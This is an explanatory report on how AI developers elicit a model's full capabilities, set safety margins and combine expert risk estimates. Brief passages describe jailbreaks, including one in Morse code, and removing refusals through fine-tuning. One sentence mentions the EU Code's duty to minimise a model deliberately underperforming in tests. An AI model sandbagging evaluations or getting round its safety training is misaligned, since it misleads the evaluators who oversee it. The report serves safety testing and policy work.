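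Developers can reduce the problem by tying early warnings to responses that take little effort and saving more disruptive ones for later. At a low warning point, a developer might only test more often and start designing safeguards. At a higher one it would finish them, and close to the threshold it would stop training or withhold the model. Anthropic moved in this direction in 2024, when it decided that its original trigger for autonomous abilities did not warrant stronger safeguards and turned it into a checkpoint for further testing. A false alarm at such a checkpoint takes some staff time, so people have less reason to explain it away.

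This only works if the later, more expensive steps remain binding. Otherwise, a developer could respond to every warning with more testing and never install any safeguards. To prevent that, it can set a deadline when the first warning comes and go ahead with the safeguards if closer testing has not ruled out the threshold by then. In the invented example, a developer that needs 150 of its 210 days to build safeguards would have 60 days to test and decide. After that, it would have to start building even if its experts still disagreed.

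## Matching the testing effort to attackers and later improvements

A low test score is evidence of safety only if the testers tried as hard as someone misusing the model would. Suppose a tester asks a model to break into a computer network, gives it one attempt and no tools, and sees it fail. A criminal with the same model may give it hacking software, run it 50 times and keep the one attempt that works. The tester's result is accurate, but only for a set-up the criminal won't use. Weak testing like this leaves the model's score below even a well-placed warning point, so the developer gets no warning.

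*Capability elicitation* means bringing out a model's full ability in testing, through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, a claim about what a model can do applies only to one test configuration unless it comes with a description of the elicitation. METR compared twelve companies' policies and found that seven commit to capability elicitation. OpenAI's policy treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

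*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is more pessimistic and says that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. It cites a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when asked in Morse code, a flaw researchers discovered only after the system's release. Harder testing can't remove this problem, but it reduces the uncertainty that the safety margin has to cover.

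### Bringing out the full ability

Testers start with a version of the model that doesn't refuse, because companies train models to decline dangerous requests, and a refusal scores zero on a test, the same as not knowing the answer. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that the released version of OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 0 on a set of long-form biology questions because it would not answer them. After the researchers trained away the refusals and trained the model further in biology, it scored above human experts.

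The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of practice among the large developers, notes that even attackers with few resources can get past a model's refusals with basic fine-tuning or a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the model's safety training).

The next step is to improve the prompts. Testers can include worked examples, ask the model to reason step by step, and tell it how much computation it has left. Many failures at this stage come from bad habits, such as assuming that a human will do part of the task or stopping to ask for clarification when nobody is there to answer. One extra sentence in the prompt often fixes this, and testers should add it before attackers do, since anyone can write it.

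The testing effort also includes tools and scaffolding. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it work in steps, use other programs and keep notes. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a checklist for AI companies, recommends often giving the model a web browser and a way to run code, plus any tools the field requires. For hacking, those would be the programs that professional hackers use.

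Testers can also use more computation per task by letting the model think longer or make more attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give an 88% chance that at least one works. That figure is relevant when an attacker can easily tell which attempt worked, as with code for breaking into a locked system. It is less relevant to advice on growing a virus, where checking each answer could take weeks in a laboratory. For such tasks, testers can let the model choose among its own answers, but this doesn't always help. When Wallace and colleagues took the most common answer from several copies of gpt-oss, its scores on two biology tests did not improve.

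Testers sometimes have a good reason to limit computation, because comparing models requires identical conditions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) allows only 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task when it estimates time horizons for hacking, so that it can compare models over the years. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this cap and the simple scaffolding understate what models can do. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. A developer shouldn't use the same score to compare models and to set a safety margin, because setting a margin requires testing under the best conditions an attacker could arrange.

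The next step is fine-tuning on tasks similar to the dangerous one, which takes more skill and money than prompting. It matters most when attackers might obtain the weights or when the company sells fine-tuning as a service.

Finally, testers read the transcripts of failed attempts to see which failures they could have avoided. The Forum's report separates failures into three groups, which call for different treatment:

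- **Easily fixable problems**, such as a bug in the test software, a leftover refusal or an answer in the wrong format. Testers fix these and run the task again, or count the attempt as a success.
- **Problems that somebody could fix for one task but not for all**, such as a model that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of computation. An attacker with a single goal can tune the set-up for that goal, so it is safer to treat these as fixable too.
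- **Real limits**, such as a wrong understanding of a technical concept. Testers try to overcome these, and count whatever remains as failures.

Testers should improve the set-up using practice tasks and keep separate tasks for the final score. Otherwise they may tune it to particular questions and learn little about the model's general ability. If a model fails easy tasks, or scores 9 out of 10 on one attempt and 0 on the next, the set-up is probably at fault.

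Testers have to judge whether each failure reflects a real limit of the model or a fixable problem, and METR's *Autonomy evals guide* warns that they can err in either direction. They may overestimate the model by treating a real limit as fixable, but for a safety margin it is worse to underestimate the model by treating a fixable problem as a real limit.

### Deciding when to stop

A team can always try another prompt, so it needs a stopping rule. One workable rule is to fix every failure that is easy to fix, then work on the five most common causes of the failures that remain. If new kinds of failure keep appearing after that, the team can stop and run the final test. The team then declares that it knows of no easy way to raise the score dramatically and doesn't expect another team to find one. The developer can check this declaration by asking another team to try. METR hopes that a small,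 experienced team can do this amount of elicitation within a month.

Outside testers sometimes get less than a month. METR apparently had about ten days to test OpenAI's o1 models in 2024. Small changes to the scaffolding raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable when time ran out. METR concluded that it could not confidently put an upper limit on what the models could do. That was the right conclusion, because the scores were only a lower bound on the models' capabilities.

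A team should therefore record why it stopped testing. If scores levelled off even though the team tried several different approaches, the final score may be close to what today's methods can achieve. If the last week of work raised the score as much as the first, the team stopped too early to make that claim, however long it had spent.

How long to continue testing also depends on the attacker. In the Forum's account, testers consider how much the expected adversaries would invest, which techniques they could use and what alternatives they have. For a small update to a familiar model, a developer may be able to use earlier assessments to estimate the gain from elicitation. A big jump in capability calls for new experiments, because the new model may respond to tools or extra computation in ways the old one did not.

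### What the EU Code requires testers to match

Appendix 3.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* makes capability elicitation a duty for companies that sign the EU's Code. They have to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise under-elicitation, and also to minimise the risk that a model underperforms on purpose. The appendix sets two further minimum requirements:

- Testers must match the elicitation ability of the misuse actors relevant to the risk scenario.
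- They must match the expected context of use, for example with equivalent scaffolding and tools. This covers the products that the company plans or is considering, as well as products it knows to be built on similar models.

The second requirement matters even if no attacker is especially skilled. If a company tests a bare chatbot but sells the model inside a programming product with web access and a command line, it has tested something weaker than what its customers will use.

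Under Appendix 3.4, test teams should have the model version with the fewest safeguards, enough computation for long runs and repeats, and engineers to fix bugs and refusals that would lower the scores. The appendix considers a testing period of at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods.

To match its testing to an attacker, a developer first has to describe the attacker, and company policies tend to be vague about this. Under Microsoft's policy, testers should extrapolate their resources to those available to the relevant actors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' policies, gives this wording 75% for matching elicitation to threat actors. The score isn't higher partly because the policy doesn't specify what resources those actors have. Even 75% seems generous, since nobody can tell whether the testing was sufficient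 without knowing those resources.

### A scale of threat actors

Companies' thresholds mostly describe attackers by skill. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology concerns novices with a basic technical background, while Meta's policy covers attackers ranging from small cells with low or moderate skills to well-resourced groups of experts. Testers can't determine from skill alone how long to work or how much to spend, so the scale below adds time, money and access.

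The figures for the professional group's people, time and money come from the Code. The computing budget in the last row is the one Wallace and colleagues assumed. All the other figures are illustrative.

| Threat actor | People | Time | Money | Access to the model | Testing that would match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | 1, with a basic technical background | a few weeks | up to EUR 1,000 | public chatbot | known jailbreaks, varied prompts, ordinary tools |
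| Small group with some training | 3 | a few months | up to EUR 50,000 | paid access through their own software | no refusals, custom scaffolding, many attempts |
| Professional group | about 10 experienced professionals | several months | up to EUR 1 million | the same, plus fine-tuning if the company sells it | specialist tools, heavy computation, fine-tuning |
| Well-funded group with the weights | 20 or more, including AI researchers | a year or more | at least $1 million for computation alone | a full copy of the model | large-scale further training on dangerous tasks |

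Attackers share their work, so these rows are not fully separate. Wallace and colleagues note that people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models. A novice who downloads one benefits from skills and computation he could not have supplied himself. A developer worried about novices should therefore also consider what stronger groups are likely to publish.

The professional group shows how large the gap in effort can be. The Code's glossary describes a non-state attacker as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on one operation. This definition was written for model security, not capability testing, and describes thieves who might break into a company. It is still a useful yardstick because Appendix 3.2 gives no numbers for misuse actors.

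If "several months" means 13 weeks, ten attackers put in 130 person-weeks. A single tester working for the Code's 20 business days puts in four person-weeks. The attackers' effort is about 32 times the tester's, and the developer has to cover the gap with more testing or a wider margin. If eight testers work for the same 20 days, they put in 32 person-weeks, and the attackers' effort is only about four times theirs. The Code's figure covers only the length of testing, so a company could comply with it and still assign far too few testers.

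Attackers who put in 32 times as much effort as the testers will not necessarily get 32 times as much out of the model. They have to spend part of their time on the crime itself, and the testers start with advantages such as a version of the model without refusals and colleagues who trained it. But the attackers may know their own field better than the testers do.

A frontier developer can match the attackers' budget more easily than their staffing. EUR 1 million over 130 person-weeks is about EUR 7,700 a week for each attacker, which has to cover wages as well as computation. A developer can spend more than that on computation without much difficulty, but it may struggle to find ten experts who are free for three months.

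Testers can turn the gap into a margin by recording how the score rises with effort. Suppose a model scores 40% after one person-week of elicitation, 46% after two and 52% after four. Each doubling of effort adds 6 points. A 32-fold increase is five more doublings, so attackers would reach 82% if the trend continued. That is well past a warning point of 70%, even though the measured score is 52%.

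The developer could then act as though the model had triggered the warning, or test the projection. Eight testers working for four weeks would cover three of the five doublings, and would reach 70% if the trend held. If the score levelled off at 55% instead, the developer would have a good reason for a narrower margin. The extrapolation is crude, because scores can also jump when somebody finds a new method, but it is better than treating 52% as the attackers' limit.

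### Leaving room for later improvement

Even a team that matches today's attackers perfectly measures only what today's methods can do. The developer needs a separate allowance for the better methods that people will find while the model is in use. If one vague buffer covers both under-testing and later improvements, a team that finds it has under-tested the model may use up the allowance for later improvements without noticing.

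Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to estimate how large such improvements had been. They reviewed methods that people apply after a model's main training, and expressed each gain as an equivalent amount of training computation. If a model trained with computation C performs as well with the new method as a model trained with C′ does without it, then:

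compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

For example, researchers fine-tuned a small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, it beat the much larger GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. Most of the methods in the review had gains above 5, and some above 20, while the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

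Gains of this size would have mattered for the six-fold buffer that Anthropic adopted in the same year. A method with a gain of 6 would have used up the whole buffer in the area where it helped, without triggering any test except the one due every three months.

Davidson and colleagues did no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains applied only to narrow tasks, and it was unclear how they would combine. The figures are also out of date, because developers now build many of these methods into the models they sell. They show that cheap improvements once produced large gains, but a developer in 2026 can't use them to decide how large a safety margin to leave.

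Two results from 2026 show that the set-up still matters. Both are on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules for itself. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official test software, usually called a harness. The harness dropped the oldest messages when the record grew long. It also discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deleted messages with summaries, the score rose to 38.3% without retraining.

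In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, published results for OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on two harnesses on the same day. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives best scores of 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness. These scores used different reasoning-effort settings, so the table compares the harnesses at the same setting.

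| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

At low effort, the gap between the harnesses was about 80 percentage points. The better harness, Provider Adapter, was also cheaper. A run at maximum effort cost about $17,300 on it and about $26,100 on the Standard harness, so a lack of money would not have held an attacker back.

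ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, which lets it compare models from different companies under the same conditions. The scores come from puzzle games, so they don't measure danger from weapons or cyberattacks. But a developer that relied on a similar harness in a dangerous field could have badly underestimated its model's capabilities. It would have had little excuse, because OpenAI had described the problem and the remedy in July, and under Appendix 3.2 the test should match the tools and scaffolding of the real product.

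A model can also improve because its developer keeps training it. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from spring 2026, the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development, and reports that it succeeded in 6 of 10. The newer checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that the earlier version had never finished, in 3 of 10 runs.

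Ten runs is a small sample, so two versions that both had a 45% chance of success would still differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The change from three successes to six is therefore weak evidence of improvement by itself, but the result on Cooling Tower makes a real one more likely. A developer that assesses one checkpoint and releases a later one needs to either test the later one or allow for the difference.

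The AISI result also shows both under-elicitation and later improvement in the same model. AISI gave each run up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still rising at that limit. The first checkpoint's result of 3 out of 10 therefore understated what it could have done with more computation, and was little guide to how the next checkpoint would perform. However, the simulated networks had no active defenders, which made them easier targets than many real ones.

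According to the Forum's report, a developer can either build in a buffer for better techniques or treat the results as valid only for a limited time. An expiry date is often the more honest choice, because the developer doesn't have to guess how good next year's techniques will be. But it only works if the developer can still act when the date arrives.

### Why open weights need the widest allowance

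When a company publishes a model's weights, anybody can download and change the model. The company can't monitor how people use the copies, block a dangerous user or withdraw the model when somebody finds a better technique. The allowance for later improvement therefore has to last for as long as anybody keeps a copy and the model could still add to the harm, whereas for a model that runs on the company's own computers, it has to last only until the company has next tested the model and responded to the results.

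OpenAI tried to measure the worst case before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues acted as an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who could not have built such a model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing, then used OpenAI's most effective methods to train it further on biology tasks with a web browser and, separately, on hacking challenges.

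The strengthened model still did worse overall than OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" threshold in both fields. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and scored lower on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the two were about equal on average. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached "High" in either field.

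This design is much stronger than testing only the released version, because on some tests that would have measured little more than refusals. It also deals well with the gap in effort between testers and attackers, because few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. But it covers only the methods available in 2025. An attacker in 2027 can apply a new technique to the same weights, and OpenAI has no way to respond.

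A wide allowance is less necessary if similar models are already available. Wallace and colleagues found that on most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, so its release added little to what attackers could do. They note that they did not strengthen the other models in the same way, so they probably underestimated them. This is a fair argument about the extra harm from one release, but it would be a poor basis for a whole industry, since every company could point to the others while the general level of capability kept rising.

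### When known under-elicitation is tolerable

Developers sometimes know that they haven't brought out a model's full ability and accept the result anyway. Anthropic had said it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation in its tests was low. A critic disputed this after the company revised its policy in October 2024. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the revision then clarified that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the model was so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take it across them.

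The argument can be sound. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar one for models that appear far from any threshold, where even a significant error in measurement would not bring them close. As a condition:

measured score + largest plausible gain from better elicitation < score that would cause concern

Suppose that a score of 60% would cause concern and a model scores 20% after light testing. Thorough elicitation once added 15 points to a similar model's score, and the developer doubles that to be careful, adding 30 points. The total of 50% is still below 60%, so the developer can reasonably put off the expensive testing. If the next model scores 35% after the same light testing, the total is 65%, and the developer can no longer put it off.

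The argument becomes circular if the low score is the only evidence that the model is far from the threshold. The developer would be using the score to show that the distance is large, then using the distance to excuse the weak test that produced the score. GPT-6 Astra's 17.5% at low effort would have looked very far from the top of the scale to anyone who had not seen the results from the other harness.

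To avoid circular reasoning, the developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the weak test. It might show that the model is less capable in every area than an older one that testers examined thoroughly, though this is weak evidence if they under-elicited the older model in the same way. The developer could also give the model the missing steps of a task and see whether it still fails the rest. If it does, it probably lacks more than a good prompt.

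The Anthropic employee's reply gave no figures for the distance or the likely gain, so readers could not check whether the condition held. It may well have held for the models of 2024. But a developer that relies on this argument should publish its estimate of the gain, say where it came from, and check the condition again for each new model.

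## Asking experts and combining their answers

To set a margin, a developer has to judge how much an attacker could raise a model's test score, how fast the next models will improve, and how a score relates to real harm. The developer can ask a few senior staff, but then outsiders see only their conclusion. Structured expert judgement is a set procedure for questioning experts and combining their answers. The result is still opinion, but other people can check who answered, what each person thought before hearing the others, and how the organisers combined the answers into one estimate.

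### Private answers, then discussion

Many of these procedures are based on the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. Experts fill in a questionnaire without meeting. The organisers then send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons and ask them to answer again, usually until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity keeps a senior or talkative person from setting the group's answer, and it lets people change their minds without embarrassment. But experts may also shift toward the middle answers simply because others gave them, so final agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

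Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried a modified Delphi in which experts talk to one another. They discuss the questions to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and do not have to reach a consensus. In the pilot scenario, a criminal group attacks a large company, and the experts estimated the chance that the group succeeds at one step, creating and installing malware. They started from professional forecasters' estimate of 25% without AI.

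The organisers first choose people with relevant but different knowledge. To assess the risk that a model helps someone make a virus, they might want a virologist, someone who teaches beginners in a laboratory, a tester who knows the model, and a scholar of past terrorist groups. Five virologists would probably share blind spots. Murray and colleagues invited 20 people from think tanks, universities, research laboratories and government, and put people from the same organisation into separate groups.

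Next the organisers need a question about something people could observe. If they ask whether a model gives "meaningful help", each expert will answer a slightly different question. They could instead ask how many out of 100 biology graduates with no laboratory experience would produce a given virus within eight weeks if they had the model. A trial could in principle supply the answer. Even specific questions leave gaps. In the pilot, the experts wanted to know how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve a problem every time or only once.

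The experts then answer privately, giving a range and a reason. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) asks for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies between them. One expert's "plausible" range may cover 60% of the possibilities and another's 95%, so the organisers need these confidence ratings to put both ranges on the same scale.

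In the pilot, the experts looked at five hacking puzzles of increasing difficulty from the Cybench benchmark. For each puzzle, they assumed it was the hardest one the criminals' AI model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read the material and enter an estimate, five to discuss it in their group, and two and a half to revise it. The fastest human team had taken about four hours to solve the fourth puzzle. The experts' estimates for that puzzle were as follows.

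| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

Discussion brought the members of each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups' averages from about 18 percentage points to about 25. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups lack technical skill, so a model this capable would help them a great deal. Group B thought that solving tidy puzzles shows little about real malware development, which is messier. With a single group, Murray and colleagues might have got one number and never learned that the experts disagreed about what the test measures. A developer can cheaply check for such disagreements by running two groups that don't communicate.

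Only seven experts answered every question in the pilot, and Murray and colleagues left out the answers of two people who had misread the question. Overall, the remaining experts thought that the AI models of the time raised the criminals' chance from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%. The individual answers are more useful than these figures. Murray and colleagues printed them in an appendix with the experts' reasons, so a reader can see who dissented and why. A developer should do the same, because a dissenter may be the only one who thought of a particular route to harm.

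### Fixing the pooling rule beforehand

Suppose three experts put the chance of a harm at 1%, 5% and 20%, and the developer has a limit of 5%. The simple average is 8.7%, so the developer holds the model back.

Another common rule averages the odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the three answers become 1/99, 5/95 and 20/80. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product:

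∛(1/99 × 5/95 × 20/80) ≈ 0.051

Odds of 0.051 correspond to a probability of 0.051 ÷ 1.051, or about 4.9%, so the developer releases the model under this rule. The median is exactly 5%, so under a median rule the outcome would depend on whether the policy reads "above 5%" or "5% or more".

The rules give different results because they are sensitive to different experts' answers. If the most optimistic expert changes her answer from 1% to 0.1%, the average falls only from 8.7% to 8.4%, while the odds rule falls from 4.9% to 2.3%. If any expert answers 0%, the pooled odds are zero, whatever the others answer.

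The average makes sense if one of the three experts is right and nobody knows which, since an equal chance of 1%, 5% and 20% comes to 8.7% overall. The advantage of the odds rule is that if all the experts learn the same new fact and agree on how strongly it counts, the organisers get the same result whether they combine the answers before or after the update. For a safety margin, the average seems the better default, because it never gives a lower figure than the odds rule when all the answers are below 50%, and one very low answer can't cancel out a high one. But the developer has to choose the rule before it sees the answers, because otherwise it could pick whichever rule gives the result it prefers.

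The problem also arises with large groups. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites a survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, roughly meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median would fall within a 10% limit and the mean would exceed it, and surveying more researchers of the same kind would not change that.

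### Cooke's classical model

Averaging gives a careful expert and a careless one the same influence. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method, known as the classical model, that weights experts by how well they answer test questions from their own field. The organisers write these "seed questions", often ten or more. They know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values that she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

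Cooke's method scores each expert on calibration and informativeness. Calibration is how well her stated chances match what happens. Over many questions, the true value should fall below her lowest value 5% of the time, between her lowest and middle values 45% of the time, between her middle and highest values 45% of the time, and above her highest value 5% of the time. Informativeness is how narrow her ranges are compared with a very uninformative answer. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and organisers can give no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off.

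For the calibration score, the organisers calculate

2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

where N is the number of seed questions, p is the expected share in each of the four bins (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%) and s is the share the expert actually got. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by bad luck, according to a standard statistical test (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom). An invented example with ten seed questions shows the effect.

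| | Truth in the four bins, lowest to highest | Calibration | Informativeness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 3.0 | 0.0054 |

Expert B gives much narrower ranges than expert A, but the truth falls outside them six times out of ten, so A ends up with over 99% of the weight. If A put the chance of a harm at 20% and B put it at 1%, the ordinary average would be 10.5% and the weighted average about 19.9%. An expert can't gain influence by giving narrow ranges that often miss the truth, because the misses sharply lower the calibration score.

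The seed questions are the weak point of Cooke's method, because they have to resemble the real question and there is no set of past AI catastrophes to draw on. Organisers can use questions whose answers will be known sooner, such as the next model's score on a test or the result of an unpublished trial, but it is uncertain whether skill at these carries over to rare disasters. Researchers also dispute how far Cooke's weights outperform equal weights on questions not used to set the weights.

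### The precedent in nuclear safety

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission relied heavily on expert judgement in NUREG-1150, its 1990 study of severe accidents at five American nuclear power plants. Engineers needed to know, for example, the pressure at which a particular containment building would fail during a meltdown, and nobody could test that on a working plant. A 1987 draft had drawn criticism for how it gathered expert opinion, so the study team adopted a more formal procedure.

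The team chose the uncertain questions that mattered most to the overall risk and assembled panels from national laboratories, universities and industry. It trained the experts in stating probabilities and gave them time to do their own analyses. The experts then discussed the evidence together, but each gave probabilities separately, in an interview with a specialist in the subject. The team gave every expert equal weight and documented the reasoning. It then used the combined answers in a computer model of the whole accident to calculate the risk as a range.

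The experts estimated parts of an accident, and the model combined their estimates. This is easier than estimating the chance of a disaster directly, and it lets critics dispute one step without rejecting the rest. However, the nuclear experts could draw on experiments and well-tested physics for many of the steps. They were also assessing physical systems such as containment buildings, whereas AI developers have to account for threat actors who look for ways around safety measures. The nuclear precedent gives AI developers a good procedure, but it doesn't show that the procedure will be as accurate for AI.

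### How expert judgement about AI has done

The most informative test so far concerns biological weapons. For its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again for each of 13 scenarios in which AI had gained a stated ability.

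The median expert put the chance at 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what went wrong in laboratory experiments. The forecasters gave similar figures. In a separate scenario, where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert's estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

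Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Institute then tested OpenAI's o3 model with SecureBio and found that it already did so in April 2025. A developer that had relied on the panel's dates would have planned its safeguards at least five years too late. The dates were the only part of the panel's work that anybody could check, because nobody can observe whether the ability multiplies the risk by five. The experts may also have imagined that a model with that score would be more useful in practice than o3 was.

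The same Institute collected the forecasts for the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, and this time the forecasters overestimated AI. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives the median forecasts by group for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

| | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, internet and AI |
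|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts fell between the other two groups. The groups were small and none of the differences reached the usual level of statistical significance, so the results don't establish that forecasting skill is more useful than knowledge of the subject. The virologists may just have forgotten how hard laboratory work is for a beginner.

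Experts greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve at a written virology test, and greatly overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. A developer can't correct both errors by moving every expert estimate in the same direction. It would do better to set warning points at lower test scores than its experts advise, and to use practical trials to find out what the scores mean.

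Parry and colleagues also tried something close to Cooke's weighting. They ranked the participants on 12 questions whose answers had become known and looked at the best 15 separately. Those 15 had put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all participants. That difference is small next to the disagreement within the whole group, where a quarter of the answers were 0.005% or lower and a quarter were 1% or higher, a 200-fold gap. The gap narrowed considerably after the participants learned the trial results and saw one another's forecasts, which may reflect both learning and the drift toward the middle that affects any Delphi exercise.

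Researchers have also tried using language models in place of experts, since models are cheap and available in any number. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of nine human experts and simulated experts to the same questions about one type of cyberattack. The models' probability estimates were close to the humans', but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, often showed much less uplift. The models' estimates were also less uncertain, especially for highly capable AI, where the human experts disagreed most.

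A developer shouldn't take close agreement among models as a sign of accuracy. On the existential-risk question, the middle 90% of the models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers gave. Models learn from much the same text, so a hundred of them may amount to only a few independent opinions.

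### Who should set the limit

Experts can estimate how likely a harm is, but how much risk is acceptable is a moral question, and Gipiškis and colleagues would not let a company settle it alone. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from an Oxford research group, asked experts who should decide this. Of the 379 people invited in autumn 2024, 166 from government, business, universities and civil society took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

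| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels that also include academia, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The survey statement that companies alone should set thresholds received the least support, although this is close to what happens under voluntary company policies. Participants' other answers help explain the low support. They strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that outsiders should be able to verify them (1.56).

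These ratings record opinions about what ought to happen, so later events cannot prove them right or wrong. Most of the people invited belonged to an expert network run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and another group might answer differently. Answers also varied with where people worked. When asked whether a company should notify an independent public body if a model exceeds a capability threshold, people in the private sector gave an average rating of 0.5, while everyone else gave 1.33. A developer that asks only its own staff can expect answers skewed in a similar way.

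One way to act on the survey is to have technical experts estimate the risk and a broader panel decide beforehand what level is too high. Then nobody who gains from a release controls both the estimate and the limit.

### The dispute over numbers

A panel can describe a risk in words, such as "unlikely but catastrophic", or with a number, such as "0.3% a year". Supporters of numbers think they make a developer's assumptions visible, while critics reply that they make a guess look like a measurement.

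Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue for risk thresholds, which set the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. If a company measures risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths, it can see whether it is spending heavily on a small danger and neglecting a larger one. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

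Other industries already have such limits. American aviation guidance allows a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British regulators have treated the risk from transporting dangerous substances as unacceptable if the chance of an accident killing 1,000 people is above 1 in 10,000 a year. In the biorisk study, the named AI ability raised the median estimate for an event at least 100 times as deadly by 1.2 percentage points, or 120 in 10,000. The comparison is loose, because the estimate covers all the AI in the world and the British limit covers one activity. But even if the experts' figure were 100 times too high, it would still be slightly above the British limit. Comparing a risk with a limit requires a number rather than a word like "unlikely", and when the gap is this large, a rough number can be enough to support a conclusion.

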